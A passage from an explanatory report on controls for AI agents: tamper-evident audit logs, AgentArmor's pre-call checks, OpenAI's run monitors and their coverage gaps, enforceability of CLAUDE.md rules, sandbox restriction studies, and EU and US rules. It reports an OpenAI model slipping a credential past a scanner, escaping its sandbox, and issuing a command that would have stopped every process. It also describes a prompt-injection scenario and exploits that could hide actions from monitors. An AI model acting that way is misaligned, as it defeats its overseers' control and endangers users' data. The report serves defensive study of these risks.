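h_6′ = H(h_5′ ‖ e_6)       differs from h_6
```

The first mismatch shows where the alteration is. But an intruder who can change entry 3 can probably also replace the stored hashes with h_3′ to h_6′, which makes the log consistent again. The auditor can detect this only with a copy of the original h_6 from somewhere the intruder couldn't reach, such as a separate machine with its own administrators.

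Deleting the end of the log is even easier. If someone removes entries 4 to 6, the email disappears from the record, but the first three entries still match their hashes because none of those hashes depends on later entries. Again, a copy of the latest hash kept elsewhere would reveal the deletion.

The whole attack takes nine seconds, so if the harness sends the latest hash to the separate machine only once a minute, an intruder may have time to delete the record of the entire run. The harness could send the hash before any action that nobody can undo. In the example, it would send h_4 before sending the email.

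A chain makes it inconvenient to prove that one entry belongs to a large log. If the customer whose file leaked wanted proof that entry 3 is genuine, she would need all the later entries to recompute the latest hash, and many of those would concern other customers. A Merkle tree avoids this. It hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the pairing and hashing until one hash, the root, remains.

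In a log of eight entries, the proof for entry 3 consists of three hashes, which cover entry 4, entries 1 and 2, and entries 5 to 8. She hashes entry 3 herself and combines the result with these three hashes in that order. If the final result equals the root, the entry belongs to the log. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of a million entries needs about log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. She still needs a trustworthy copy of the root, for the same reason that the auditor needs a trustworthy h_6.

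### What hashing cannot show

Hashes protect entries only after they have been added to the log. If the harness sends the email but never records it, the remaining entries still form a valid chain. If a bug makes the harness write "file 131" when it opened file 310, the false entry also gets a valid hash.

Audit logs can be incomplete in practice. In 2025, Microsoft 365 Copilot could read a file for a user without recording the access in the customer's audit log, as Pistachio and heise online's *AI assistant* describe. Pistachio found the flaw on 4 July while testing a product that relied on the log, and warns that it could happen by accident. According to its post, Microsoft classified the flaw as "important" and scheduled a full fix for 17 August, but did not plan to tell customers that their logs might be incomplete. The post adds that Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had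 reported the same problem a year earlier. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) lists the case in a database of AI incidents, although no specific harm was known.

Changes to an agent's settings can go unrecorded too. Datadog Security Labs found that Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, failed to log some administrative activities that Microsoft's documentation said it would. If someone switches off an agent's email rule and the change isn't logged, an investigator may wrongly conclude that the rule was on during an attack and failed to stop it.

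A company can look for missing entries by comparing the trail with a record from another system. If the mail server has sent 412 messages from the assistant's account and the trail contains 411, either the logging failed or something sent an email without going through the harness. The comparison works only if the assistant has its own account. The company can also perform each kind of action in a test account and check that the expected entry appears, which is roughly how Pistachio came across the Copilot flaw.

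### Checking the trace before each call

A complete and honest trail can do more than support an investigation. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTARMOR*, treat an agent's trace as if it were a computer program. (They work at ByteDance and are not the team behind AgentSpec.) Programmers already have tools that trace how data moves through a program and whether secret data can reach a public output. AgentArmor applies the same kind of analysis to the run so far, before the next tool call executes:

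1. It collects the developer's instructions, the user's request, the model's reasoning if available, and every tool call and result.
2. A language model decides which earlier texts led the agent to choose each tool and which supplied each argument. AgentArmor draws these links as a graph.
3. A registry adds effects that the trace doesn't mention. For example, a command that copies a code repository also creates a folder on the machine.
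4. AgentArmor gives each item in the graph a confidentiality level and an integrity level, and works out the levels of anything derived from it.
5. If a planned action breaks a rule, AgentArmor rejects the whole run.

Integrity here means how far the agent may trust the item. If C is confidentiality and I is integrity, data may flow from x to y only if

C(x) ≤ C(y) and I(x) ≥ I(y)

Secret data must not go somewhere public, and untrusted data must not influence anything that requires trust. An item derived from several sources takes the highest confidentiality level and the lowest integrity level among them.

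In the support-ticket attack, the customer file has high confidentiality and an outside mailbox has low confidentiality, so attaching the file breaks the first condition. The address came from the ticket, which has low integrity, so using it also breaks the second condition if the company requires trusted recipients for outgoing email. AgentArmor ends the run after a single violation, which makes it both an action check and a very strict circuit breaker.

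Wang and colleagues compared it with other defences on AgentDojo, the simulated tasks that the teams behind Progent and AttriGuard also used.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 73% |
| AgentArmor | 3% | 72% |
| Progent | 2% | 64% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 48% |

AgentArmor stopped almost as many attacks as the two systems with stricter rules and completed more tasks than either. Shi and colleagues, who built Progent, reported that Progent maintained usefulness on the same benchmark, so the nine-percentage-point loss in a rival team's test deserves some caution. CaMeL's larger loss is consistent with other measurements. CaMeL labels data by fixed rules, whereas AgentArmor uses a language model that can classify a particular ticket as having had no influence on a particular call. This lets many harmless tasks finish, but the guarantee then depends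 on those classifications being correct.

The model also has to read the hostile text to make that judgement. Anthropic hides tool results from auto mode's classifier for this reason. Wang and colleagues report results for nine kinds of fixed attack, though they describe AgentArmor as insensitive to adaptive attacks too. They concede that errors in the model's reasoning could allow a bypass. The 3% doesn't estimate how well AgentArmor would do against an attacker who studies it.

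AgentArmor is weakest when the user tells the agent to follow the instructions in a file. By default it then trusts the file, and it caught only 40% of the successful attacks in the category where this happens most. Attacks in that category were rarely successful with GPT-4o, though, succeeding 4% of the time without AgentArmor and 2% with it. A stricter setting that distrusts such files catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate work.

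Across all nine kinds of attack, AgentArmor detected 93% of the attacks that would have succeeded against GPT-4o and wrongly stopped 2% of the other runs. Most runs in a real company contain no attack, so false alarms could still outnumber correct halts. If an injection hijacks one run in 1,000, the same guess as before, then in 100,000 runs AgentArmor would correctly halt 93 of the 100 hijacked ones and wrongly halt about 2,000 others, so only about one halt in 22 would be justified. This estimate is rough because the benchmark's harmless runs included some in which the agent had ignored an injection, and ordinary work may cause fewer false alarms.

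An attacker can trip AgentArmor on purpose to disrupt work, as with other circuit breakers. The GPT-4o agent with AgentArmor completed 48% of its users' tasks under attack, compared with 72% without an attack.

### Monitoring a whole run

OpenAI also monitors sequences of actions, but it built its system to catch unwanted actions by its own models, not prompt injection. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what went wrong during internal use of a model that can work on one problem for very long periods. In one case, the model got a credential past a scanner that had blocked its first attempt. OpenAI concluded that each step in a sequence can look acceptable even when nobody would approve the outcome.

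Another of its examples closely resembles a prompt injection, though there was no attacker. OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the written instructions for the public benchmark it was working on called for posting them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, then followed the benchmark's instructions. A monitor that compares the run with the user's instructions could catch this whether the conflicting text came from a harmless benchmark or a malicious ticket.

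After these incidents, OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that reviews each run in progress. If the run seems to be getting around a user's restriction or a safety boundary, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume it after a false alarm. The monitor is therefore a circuit breaker triggered by a model's judgement about the audit trail.

OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI rated all the misses low-severity. OpenAI published no counts, and the model didn't necessarily misbehave the same way on each replay. The rating looks generous for one miss, in which the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on that machine. The command did no damage only because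 it timed out. OpenAI restored limited access and reported several weeks without serious circumvention. This is encouraging, but it doesn't test the monitor against an outside attacker.

Injected text may also reach this kind of monitor, since the monitor reviews the entire run. A company can limit the damage by letting the monitor only pause the run and raise an alert. An attacker who misleads the monitor can then make it miss an attack or interrupt legitimate work, but can't use it to send a file.

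A larger monitoring system followed in August 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), small detectors first inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the tool calls, the available reasoning and the full sequence of activity. The investigators look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

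OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags concerning activity. For a likely violation of a critical boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. At that time, the pause depended on people following an instruction, although The Next Web describes it as the run stopping. In the September incident described earlier, they took two and a half hours. Even if everyone meets the targets, a harmful run can continue for an hour, so the system is much better suited to long research runs than to an attack that needs three calls.

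### What monitoring costs

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it covers (the computing power the monitored models use to produce output), though the figure varies considerably between workloads. The overall increase depends on how much of OpenAI's inference is monitored. If half were, the increase would be about 10%. The Next Web reports that OpenAI hasn't disclosed the actual share, and that a spokesperson said customers won't have to pay for the monitoring.

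Without the stages, the cost could be far higher. Suppose each action adds 500 tokens to the trail and a monitor rereads all of it after every action. Over n actions, it reads

500 × (1 + 2 + … + n) = 250n(n + 1) tokens

For 100 actions, that is about 2.5 million tokens, or roughly 50 times the length of the finished trail. The agent's own model rereads its history in a similar way, and both can save work by storing intermediate results. Still, a company has a strong reason to start with a detector that needs little compute and use a thorough investigator only when the detector flags something. But the investigator never examines an attack that the detector misses. If the detector flags 95% of harmful runs and the investigator recognises 95% of those, the system catches about 90%.

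AgentArmor's main drawback is delay, because the tool call has to wait for the analysis. In its tests, tasks took 20.89 seconds, compared with 11.24 for Progent and 46.72 for CaMeL. Building the graph, which uses a language model to determine what influenced what, took 69.6% of the time and 72% of the tokens (13,609). Working out and checking the levels took only 1.13 seconds. A harness that recorded each value's source during the run could avoid some of the graph-building work, but it couldn't identify which sentence in a ticket had influenced the model's choice of tool.

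### How much activity the monitors cover

A monitor can't halt a run if it never receives the run's audit trail. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, two outside researchers examined OpenAI's internal monitoring. One came from METR, which evaluates the capabilities and risks of AI models, and the other from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes their access as unusually deep. They could read OpenAI's code, documentation and monitoring prompts, and they interviewed about a dozen of its staff.

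CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports an estimate that about 75% to 94% of certain agent traffic was eligible for monitoring. The estimate covers models at least as capable as GPT-5.5. According to Cross (2026), in *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring*, it applies only to internal traffic through the Responses API, which software uses to request output from OpenAI's models, and could be too high or too low. For internal use of the coding agent Codex, the figure was 99.2%.

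"Eligible" means only that the system could have monitored the traffic. If a monitor recognised a hypothetical 90% of the harmful runs it received, and harmful runs were spread evenly across the traffic, coverage of 75% to 94% would reduce overall detection to between 68% and 85%. Overall detection would be lower if harmful runs were concentrated in unmonitored traffic. That could happen even if no attacker planned it, for example if unusual experiments used their own software and also carried more risk.

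The researchers also found an exploit that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's recent actions from monitoring, and two settings that could have switched monitoring off for new agents. These findings concern what agents could do in principle, but they show why the software that writes and forwards the trail needs the same protection from the agent as a policy engine's rules do.

The results describe the system as of 21 July or earlier, before OpenAI introduced broader monitoring in August. OpenAI has since told the researchers that it patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they haven't verified this. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* adds that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. Outsiders therefore can't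 check how the researchers arrived at their estimate. The estimate is still better evidence than a company's description of its own coverage, because the researchers could compare the description with the code.

### The privacy cost of full logs

An audit trail that records everything the agent reads also duplicates any company secrets in that material. After the support assistant opens customer file 310, the log contains a copy of the file that security staff, outside contractors or an intruder may be able to read. The log also records what employees ask the assistant, which may include questions about their health or their managers.

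Microsoft's main audit log for its office software records only metadata about Copilot, such as the fact that an interaction took place, and omits the prompts and responses for privacy and security reasons. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* explains that investigators can collect the prompts through a separate Microsoft tool for legal and compliance searches.

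In the ticket attack, a log that kept each call's arguments but no text would show that file 310 went to an outside address. It would refer to ticket 4821 but not include the hidden instruction, so an investigator couldn't recover the wording if somebody had deleted the ticket. A live monitor may need the full text to recognise the attack, but the company doesn't have to keep that text after the run. It could keep the calls and decisions for a year and delete the text after a month unless an alert has marked the run for investigation.

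A hash chain seems to rule out such deletions, but it can accommodate them. The harness stores the ticket's text in a separate encrypted store with tighter access, and puts only its fingerprint in the trail:

f = H(r ‖ text)

Here r is a long random number that the harness keeps with the text. As long as the text exists, an investigator can use the fingerprint f to prove that nobody has changed it. Once the company deletes the text and r, the fingerprint remains and the chain still verifies. Without r, someone could recover a short text from its fingerprint by guessing. For example, a computer can quickly hash all ten billion ten-digit phone numbers and find the match.

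This arrangement doesn't protect personal data in the entries themselves, such as the recipient's address in entry 4. A company can replace the address with a code and keep the key elsewhere, but then an investigator needs access to the key before she can warn anyone. Laws that require companies to keep logs may also prevent them from deleting entries as soon as they would like. The company should decide in advance who can open the text and the key in an emergency, so that someone investigating a suspicious email at night doesn't have to wait for permission to see where it went.

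## Written policies compared with enforced controls

A rule about who may open the logs at night is a written policy. It works only if the person on duty knows and follows it. Written policies for agents can address employees, the model, or whole organisations, as laws and standards do.

### What each kind can do during an attack

Suppose the support company's security handbook forbids staff to send a customer file outside the company without a manager's approval. In the ticket attack, the staff member has asked for a summary and doesn't know that the assistant is emailing a file, so she has no reason to apply the rule. The handbook can help before an attack if it leads an engineer to restrict the email tool, and during a slower attack if it specifies who may shut the assistant down. A clear shutdown rule might have shortened the delay in OpenAI's September incident.

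Instructions to the model include the system prompt, where a developer sets out how the assistant should behave, and files such as CLAUDE.md, where developers keep a project's instructions for Claude Code. These are the only written policies that the model reads during the run. If the system prompt forbids emailing customer files to outside addresses, the model may refuse to write the email at step 6, or it may follow the hidden text in the ticket instead.

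No one consults laws or standards while an agent is running, and no regulator can step in during a theft that takes nine seconds. But a law can require a company to build a log and a stop control beforehand, and penalise it afterwards if it didn't.

### The argument for enforcing rules outside the model

The case for enforcement rests on three premises:

1. A written rule affects what happens only through a reader who applies it.
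2. Once an agent has read injected text, the attacker can influence that reader.
3. A check outside the model can reach its decision without reading the injected text.

If all three are true, the check can still block an action after the attacker has gotten the model to break the written rule. The email rule described earlier works this way.

A written rule needs a reader, but the reader needn't be the agent under attack. An engineer can read the handbook and remove the agent's email tool weeks before a hostile ticket arrives. Every policy engine depends on a reader like this, because somebody has to decide what the engine should forbid. The need for a reader is therefore a reason not to rely on written rules at the moment the agent acts, but it doesn't justify doing without them.

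The attacker has limited influence over the model, since the best current models ignore nearly all injections on a single attempt. Written instructions also change behaviour when nobody is attacking. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) cites a review by Rashidi for the finding that removing one sentence that declared the agent's scope raised the rate of out-of-scope actions from 0% to 17.1%. A team that deleted its CLAUDE.md file on the grounds that prose isn't security would probably get a worse-behaved agent. But an instruction only lowers the chance that the model attempts a harmful action and can't rule it out, so a persistent attacker may still get one through.

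The third premise holds for a policy engine that checks the recipient's address, but not for AgentArmor, whose model reads the hostile text. It holds partly for auto mode's classifier, which never receives the ticket. But the classifier's block rules are themselves written in prose, and it applies them to tool calls that a hijacked model may have written.

How much the attacker can influence what the decision-maker reads therefore matters more than whether a rule is written in prose or code. By that standard, a prose rule is stronger when a separate model applies it to the user's request and the proposed call than when it is in CLAUDE.md, but it is still weaker than a fixed rule that restricts the recipient.

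The conclusion is also only that the check can hold. It will hold only if someone has written the right rule and every route to the harmful action passes through the check. Rashidi's review, again as Yan cites it, describes the lists of forbidden commands that products ship as 69.0% to 98.6% fragile. Software must also be able to apply the rule, and it can't apply many of the rules developers write for agents.

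### How many written rules have a matching control

Yan measured how often Claude Code already provides a control that could enforce what developers have written in their CLAUDE.md files. The study proceeded in four steps:

1. Yan searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for CLAUDE.md files on 14 August 2026. Of 647 repositories examined, 481 met the conditions for inclusion, such as a file of at least 500 characters, mostly in English.
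2. A program split each file into lines or sentences and kept the 4,661 segments that contained words such as "must", "never" or "do not".
3. Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether ignoring each segment could cause a security or privacy harm. If so, it also judged whether Claude Code documented a control that could apply the same rule without extra code, and had to name the control.
4. Two security practitioners independently labelled a sample of 180 segments without seeing the model's answers or each other's.

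A control counted as a match only if it covered the whole rule: the action, its target, the condition that makes it wrong, and who must approve it. A control that worked only by also blocking many safe actions didn't count. "Do not run rails credentials" has a match because Claude Code can deny that exact command. There is no match for "Never commit secrets or tokens" because the built-in controls can test commands and file paths but can't check the content of a commit (a saved change to the code) for secrets.

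The model classified 870 segments as security rules and found a matching control for 144 of them, or 16.6%. The human labels suggest that the true share is lower.

| Who judged, and how strictly | Security rules with a matching control | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, all 870 rules | 16.6% | 12.5% to 21.4% |
| One practitioner, loose reading | 14.3% | 7.6% to 23.4% |
| Two practitioners, strict reading, disagreements settled | 4.4% | 2.6% to 6.7% |

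Yan treats 4.4% as the main result. It differs from 16.6% for two reasons, and the published accuracy figures make it possible to separate them. The practitioners' agreed labels upheld only 35.0% of the matches that the model had found, which reduces 144 matches to about 50. The model had also overlooked many security rules. Of the segments it classified as security rules, 89.4% were correct, but it found only 67.2% of those that the practitioners recognised. The estimated number of security rules therefore rises from 870 to

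870 × 0.894 / 0.672 ≈ 1,157

and 50 / 1,157 is about 4.4%. Correcting the matches alone would have given 5.8%, so most of the difference comes from matches that the practitioners rejected.

This happened partly because the model's instructions told it to count uncertain cases as matches. When it was wrong, it had usually noticed a command, path or domain that a permission rule could block and ignored the rest of the sentence. For example, Claude Code can block the command in "Run npm publish only when cutting a release", but a permission rule can't check whether the developer is cutting a release. Other rejected matches depended on a file's content, another system's state, or where data was going. The email rule from the support-ticket example would probably fail the strict test too, because a pattern that matches one tool call doesn't record whether the agent has already read a ticket.

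The two practitioners agreed on 111 of the 115 segments that both regarded as security rules, so other people following the same guide would probably reach similar labels. The guide itself is debatable because its strict standard rejects controls that enforce more than the written rule requires, such as making Claude Code ask for approval before every npm publish. A developer who publishes twice a year might welcome that protection and hardly notice the interruption, but extra requests for a command that the agent runs all day would bring back approval fatigue. The 4.4% figure counts only exact matches, so it understates how many rules a company could partly enforce with settings it already has.

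It is also not an estimate of how many rules software could enforce, because the study excluded hooks, which are programs that developers write to run before or after a tool call, on the grounds that they require code. In a separate pass, the model classified another 446 of the 870 rules (51.3%) as enforceable with added code, 181 (20.8%) as needing open-ended judgement, and 99 (11.4%) as depending on information the control couldn't get, such as whether someone had approved the action. If those classifications are right, most of the gap comes from controls that nobody has written yet, rather than from rules that no fixed check could apply. But nobody verified the classifications by hand, and most of the matches the same model had reported were wrong.

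The figures may not describe large, established projects, because GitHub returns search results in order of relevance and caps their number, and 58% of the repositories had no stars (the site's equivalent of a "like"). The search for rule words missed about a third of the security rules in 50 files that a practitioner read in full. On a second collection of CLAUDE.md files, the model found matches for 25.1% of the security rules, but the practitioners didn't label any of those. Yan also measured only whether a control exists. A repository may never have switched on a matching control, or may enforce an unmatched rule in another way.

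Developers get no warning when a rule in CLAUDE.md can't be enforced. Enforceable and unenforceable rules take the same form there, and their wording is little help in telling them apart. The model found a match for 23% of the rules whose first rule word was "never" and 11% of those whose first was "only", with wide margins of error. Yan suggests that the platform show beside each rule whether a control backs it, and mark the others as advice. This would help even if the share of matches never rose, because a developer who knows that "never commit secrets" is only advice can install a scanner.

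### What enforcement costs an agent that was never told the rules

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues at Accomplish AI, 2026) studied agents under security policies in which the operating system enforced every restriction. The researchers didn't tell the agents about the restrictions, so an agent discovered a limit only when something it tried to do failed. The results therefore contain no evidence on whether agents comply with policies stated to them. The study measured the lost work and extra spending that enforcement caused, but it didn't test whether the restrictions would stop an attacker.

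The researchers ran 12 models, each in a fixed harness, on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming and system-administration problems. Each model tried each task three times at three levels of restriction. At the first level, the agent had full administrator rights, an open network and a writable file system. At the second, it lost administrator rights. At the third, it could reach only a fixed list of 205 internet domains and its vendor's service, and could write only to a few folders.

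Every model succeeded less often and cost more at the strictest level, but the size of each change varied by model. Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, by 7.1 percentage points, while its average cost per task rose by 167.3%. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell the most, by 18.3 points, and its cost rose by 21.4%. These figures come from three attempts per task and have no confidence intervals, so they don't support a ranking of the models.

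Some of the loss was unavoidable. Seven of the 89 tasks required something that the policy forbade, so no obedient agent could have completed them. On the other 82, the losses ranged from 2.4 to 13.5 points. The outcomes on those tasks, over all 12 models, were:

| Outcome | No restrictions | Strictest policy |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 72.5% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 16.4% |
| Finished with a wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% |
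| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.7% |

Blocked agents rarely gave up. Davidovich and colleagues ran two of the tasks 100 times each at the strictest level with GPT-5.6 Luna, and the median cost of each was roughly triple that of unrestricted runs. They read all 200 records and attributed the increase almost entirely to workarounds, such as building tools from source code because the usual download was unavailable. The workarounds stayed within the policy, since the operating system would have stopped any that didn't.

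This persistence makes trip conditions harder to set. Even with no attacker involved, runs that hit the network restriction recorded 10.5 denied operations on average, though a few tasks accounted for much of the total. A circuit breaker that counted such denials could halt many honest runs, because an agent that doesn't know the rules looks much like one trying to break them. Telling the agent which domains it may use would probably prevent some of the wasted attempts, and would make the remaining denials more informative. Davidovich and colleagues didn't test this, but the likely benefit is a good reason to state an enforced rule in the agent's instructions as well.

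A company can also predict much of a policy's effect on task success before it deploys an agent. The benchmark supplies a reference solution for each task, and 50 of these still worked under the strictest policy. On those tasks the success rate fell only from 73.8% to 71.8%. On the 32 tasks where the reference solution failed but another permitted solution existed, it fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. So if the normal way of doing a job still works under a policy, the policy will probably reduce an agent's success rate only slightly. For the support assistant, a ban on outside email should have no effect on summarising tickets but should greatly reduce its success at answering them.

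### A comparison from finance

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US financial regulator, describes a failure in which written procedures and automatic limits were both missing. On 1 August 2012, a faulty update caused the brokerage firm's order router, the software that sends trades to the market, to turn 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million. The firm had set a $2 million limit on the account that held the unwanted positions, but no software enforced it. The main monitoring tool relied on people to spot problems, gave no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits. An automatic limit would have been the more general protection, because it would have worked whatever had caused the excess orders. But the SEC also found that a written procedure could have prevented the event, because a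 technician had missed one of eight servers during the update and no rule required a colleague to check. Staff also had no guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, and one attempted repair made the problem worse. These are a regulator's judgements about what might have happened, and Knight settled the case for $12 million without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013). They suggest that written procedures work best before an automated system starts, and automatic limits once it is running.

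### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Four of its articles concern logs and the ability to stop a system:

| Article | Who it binds | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider (the developer) | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
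| 14 | Provider | People must be able to oversee the system, and to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt |
| 19 | Provider | It must keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer (the organisation that uses the system) | It must assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor its operation, suspend its use if it presents a serious risk, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

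None of these duties applies yet. They were due on 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them shortly before that date. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, including hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as medical devices.

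The support assistant probably isn't a high-risk system, so its owner wouldn't have these duties even after 2027. An agent that reads job applications and ranks the candidates would be high-risk, and it faces the same danger because any applicant can hide an instruction in a CV. The four articles would ensure that an investigator had a log and that someone could stop the agent, but they don't require software to check each action before it takes effect. Article 15 comes closer by requiring high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to manipulate them, but it lets the provider choose the controls.

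### The proposed AI Kill Switch Act

In the United States, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would turn a kill switch from a product feature into a legal duty for the largest developers. It covers AI systems whose training used computing power worth more than $100 million at cloud prices, and only companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would have to write rules that require these companies to be able to:

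- stop the model from producing output;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use;
- shut the system down.

Companies would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it. Once the department had determined, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that such an incident had occurred, it could order a company to act. An appeal wouldn't suspend the order. Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions.

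Some covered incidents must involve at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Others have no such threshold, including a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. Read literally, that describes a support assistant that follows malicious instructions in a ticket. It is unclear whether the drafters meant to include prompt injection, and the department's rules would presumably have to settle it. The definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens in red-teaming or other structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill's introduction, began inside such a test with an unreleased model. The breach behind the bill might therefore not count as a covered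 incident.

Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9917. On 26 November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January 2027, when it would otherwise lapse and have to be reintroduced. IT Brew mentions a separate Senate bill, announced in September, that proposes an "emergency button".

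If it passed, the act would do little for a company whose agent has just read a hostile ticket. The model's developer would control the switch but wouldn't know what the company's staff had asked for, and a government order would take far longer than the theft. The act would be more useful against a harmful run that lasted for days, or one in which many customers' agents misbehaved at once. The ability to suspend a single account matters in such cases, because shutting down a whole model could halt hospitals and banks as well as the attacker. The bill would require the department to consider that risk and milder measures, such as slowing the model down, disabling one capability or moving dependent services to an earlier version.

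### Official guidance

The US government also issued two sets of non-binding guidance in 2026. On 1 May, CISA and the NSA, the US cybersecurity and signals-intelligence agencies, published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* with their counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems* describes it as a 30-page document with over 100 recommendations for organisations that build or use agents. The guidance names indirect prompt injection as a risk and warns that governance mechanisms designed for people may not work for autonomous agents.

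The agencies recommend both written policies and enforced controls. Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI* quotes them as calling for updated governance policies and "centralized policy decision points for each action", which closely resemble a policy engine. They also advise organisations to start with low-risk tasks and to put reversibility ahead of efficiency. That is sound advice for the support assistant, whose most dangerous action is sending an email that can't be taken back.

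NIST, the NSA and CISA published the later guide, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, on 16 October. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that a recent executive order tells federal agencies to use the term in official communications. The guide lists ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents.

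The guide's central term is a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the guide counts an action as instructed if it came from the operator or from "any adversarial source". So an agent that emails a customer file because of instructions in a ticket has not caused a control incident, though it might have if it had acted on its own initiative. The agencies distinguish control incidents from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, in which somebody attacks a system, because in a control incident the AI system itself is the source of the trouble and needs a different repair. But people responding to an alert often can't tell which kind of incident it is until they have read the log, and they have to stop the agent in either case.

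Most of the practices would help against injection anyway. The guide recommends giving agents only the access they need, sending their network traffic through a monitored gateway with a strict list of permitted destinations, and building ways to shut them down quickly. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that operators should have shutdown policies for unintended activity, monitor outages and tampering. Before restarting an agent, they should confirm that the monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms all work. These are written policies about enforced controls, and a company deploying agents could adopt them without change.

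In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga criticises the guide, partly for leaving injection out of its definition. He also points out that the monitoring it recommends covers the model, harness, host machine and network, but not the identities and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts. Mitiga has an interest in finding such gaps, but this one matters to companies that use another company's agent. The agent's vendor may hold the full record of what the agent read and did, while the customer holds the logs of its own mail system and file store. The customer can revoke the agent's access to those systems without waiting for the vendor.

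## What tests and field experience show about reliability

Official guidance recommends restricted permissions, monitored gateways and fast shutdown. Researchers estimate how often such controls work mainly by attacking agents in simulated workplaces, where they can repeat the same attack with and without a control.

### Attack success and task completion

The attack success rate is the share of attacks in a test that achieve the attacker's goal. The task completion rate is the share of the user's tasks that the agent finishes, and researchers measure it both with and without an attack. Researchers need both rates because a control that blocks every tool call lowers the attack success rate to 0% but leaves the agent useless.

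*AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared its own defence with several others, including a detector that scans incoming text for injections. The detector stopped every attack in five of the seven sets tested, but when nobody was attacking, the agent completed only 40% of its tasks with the detector, compared with 85% without it.

In tests of direct injection, an agent using another detector, DataSentinel, completed 89% of its tasks when there was no attack, close to the 94% it completed undefended. Under the simplest attack it completed none, because DataSentinel ends the run when it detects an attack. It therefore works like a circuit breaker that trips at the first alarm, and anyone who can set off the alarm can stop the agent's work.

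An agent can also score well on security tests because it makes too many errors to carry out an attack. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) reports that attacks on an undefended Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 15% for the larger Llama 3.3 70B. The small model made errors in 19% to 35% of its tool calls, so many runs failed before the attack could take effect. It completed about a third of its harmless tasks.

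### Whether the model was persuaded and whether the action ran

For an injection to cause harm, as in the support-ticket attack, the model has to propose a harmful action and the harness has to run it. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* distinguishes these steps and counts an attack as successful only if an unauthorised call reaches the tool and has a real effect outside the agent. If the model proposes the call but a control blocks it, the attack counts as failed.

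If the agent proposes the harmful action at most once per run, the two parts multiply:

attack success rate = share of attacks that persuade the model × false-negative rate of the control

Suppose one control misses 10% of harmful actions and protects a model that follows injected instructions in half of all attacks. The attack success rate is 5%. If a second control misses 90% of harmful actions but protects a model that follows injected instructions in only 2% of attacks, the rate is 1.8%, which is lower even though the control is much worse.

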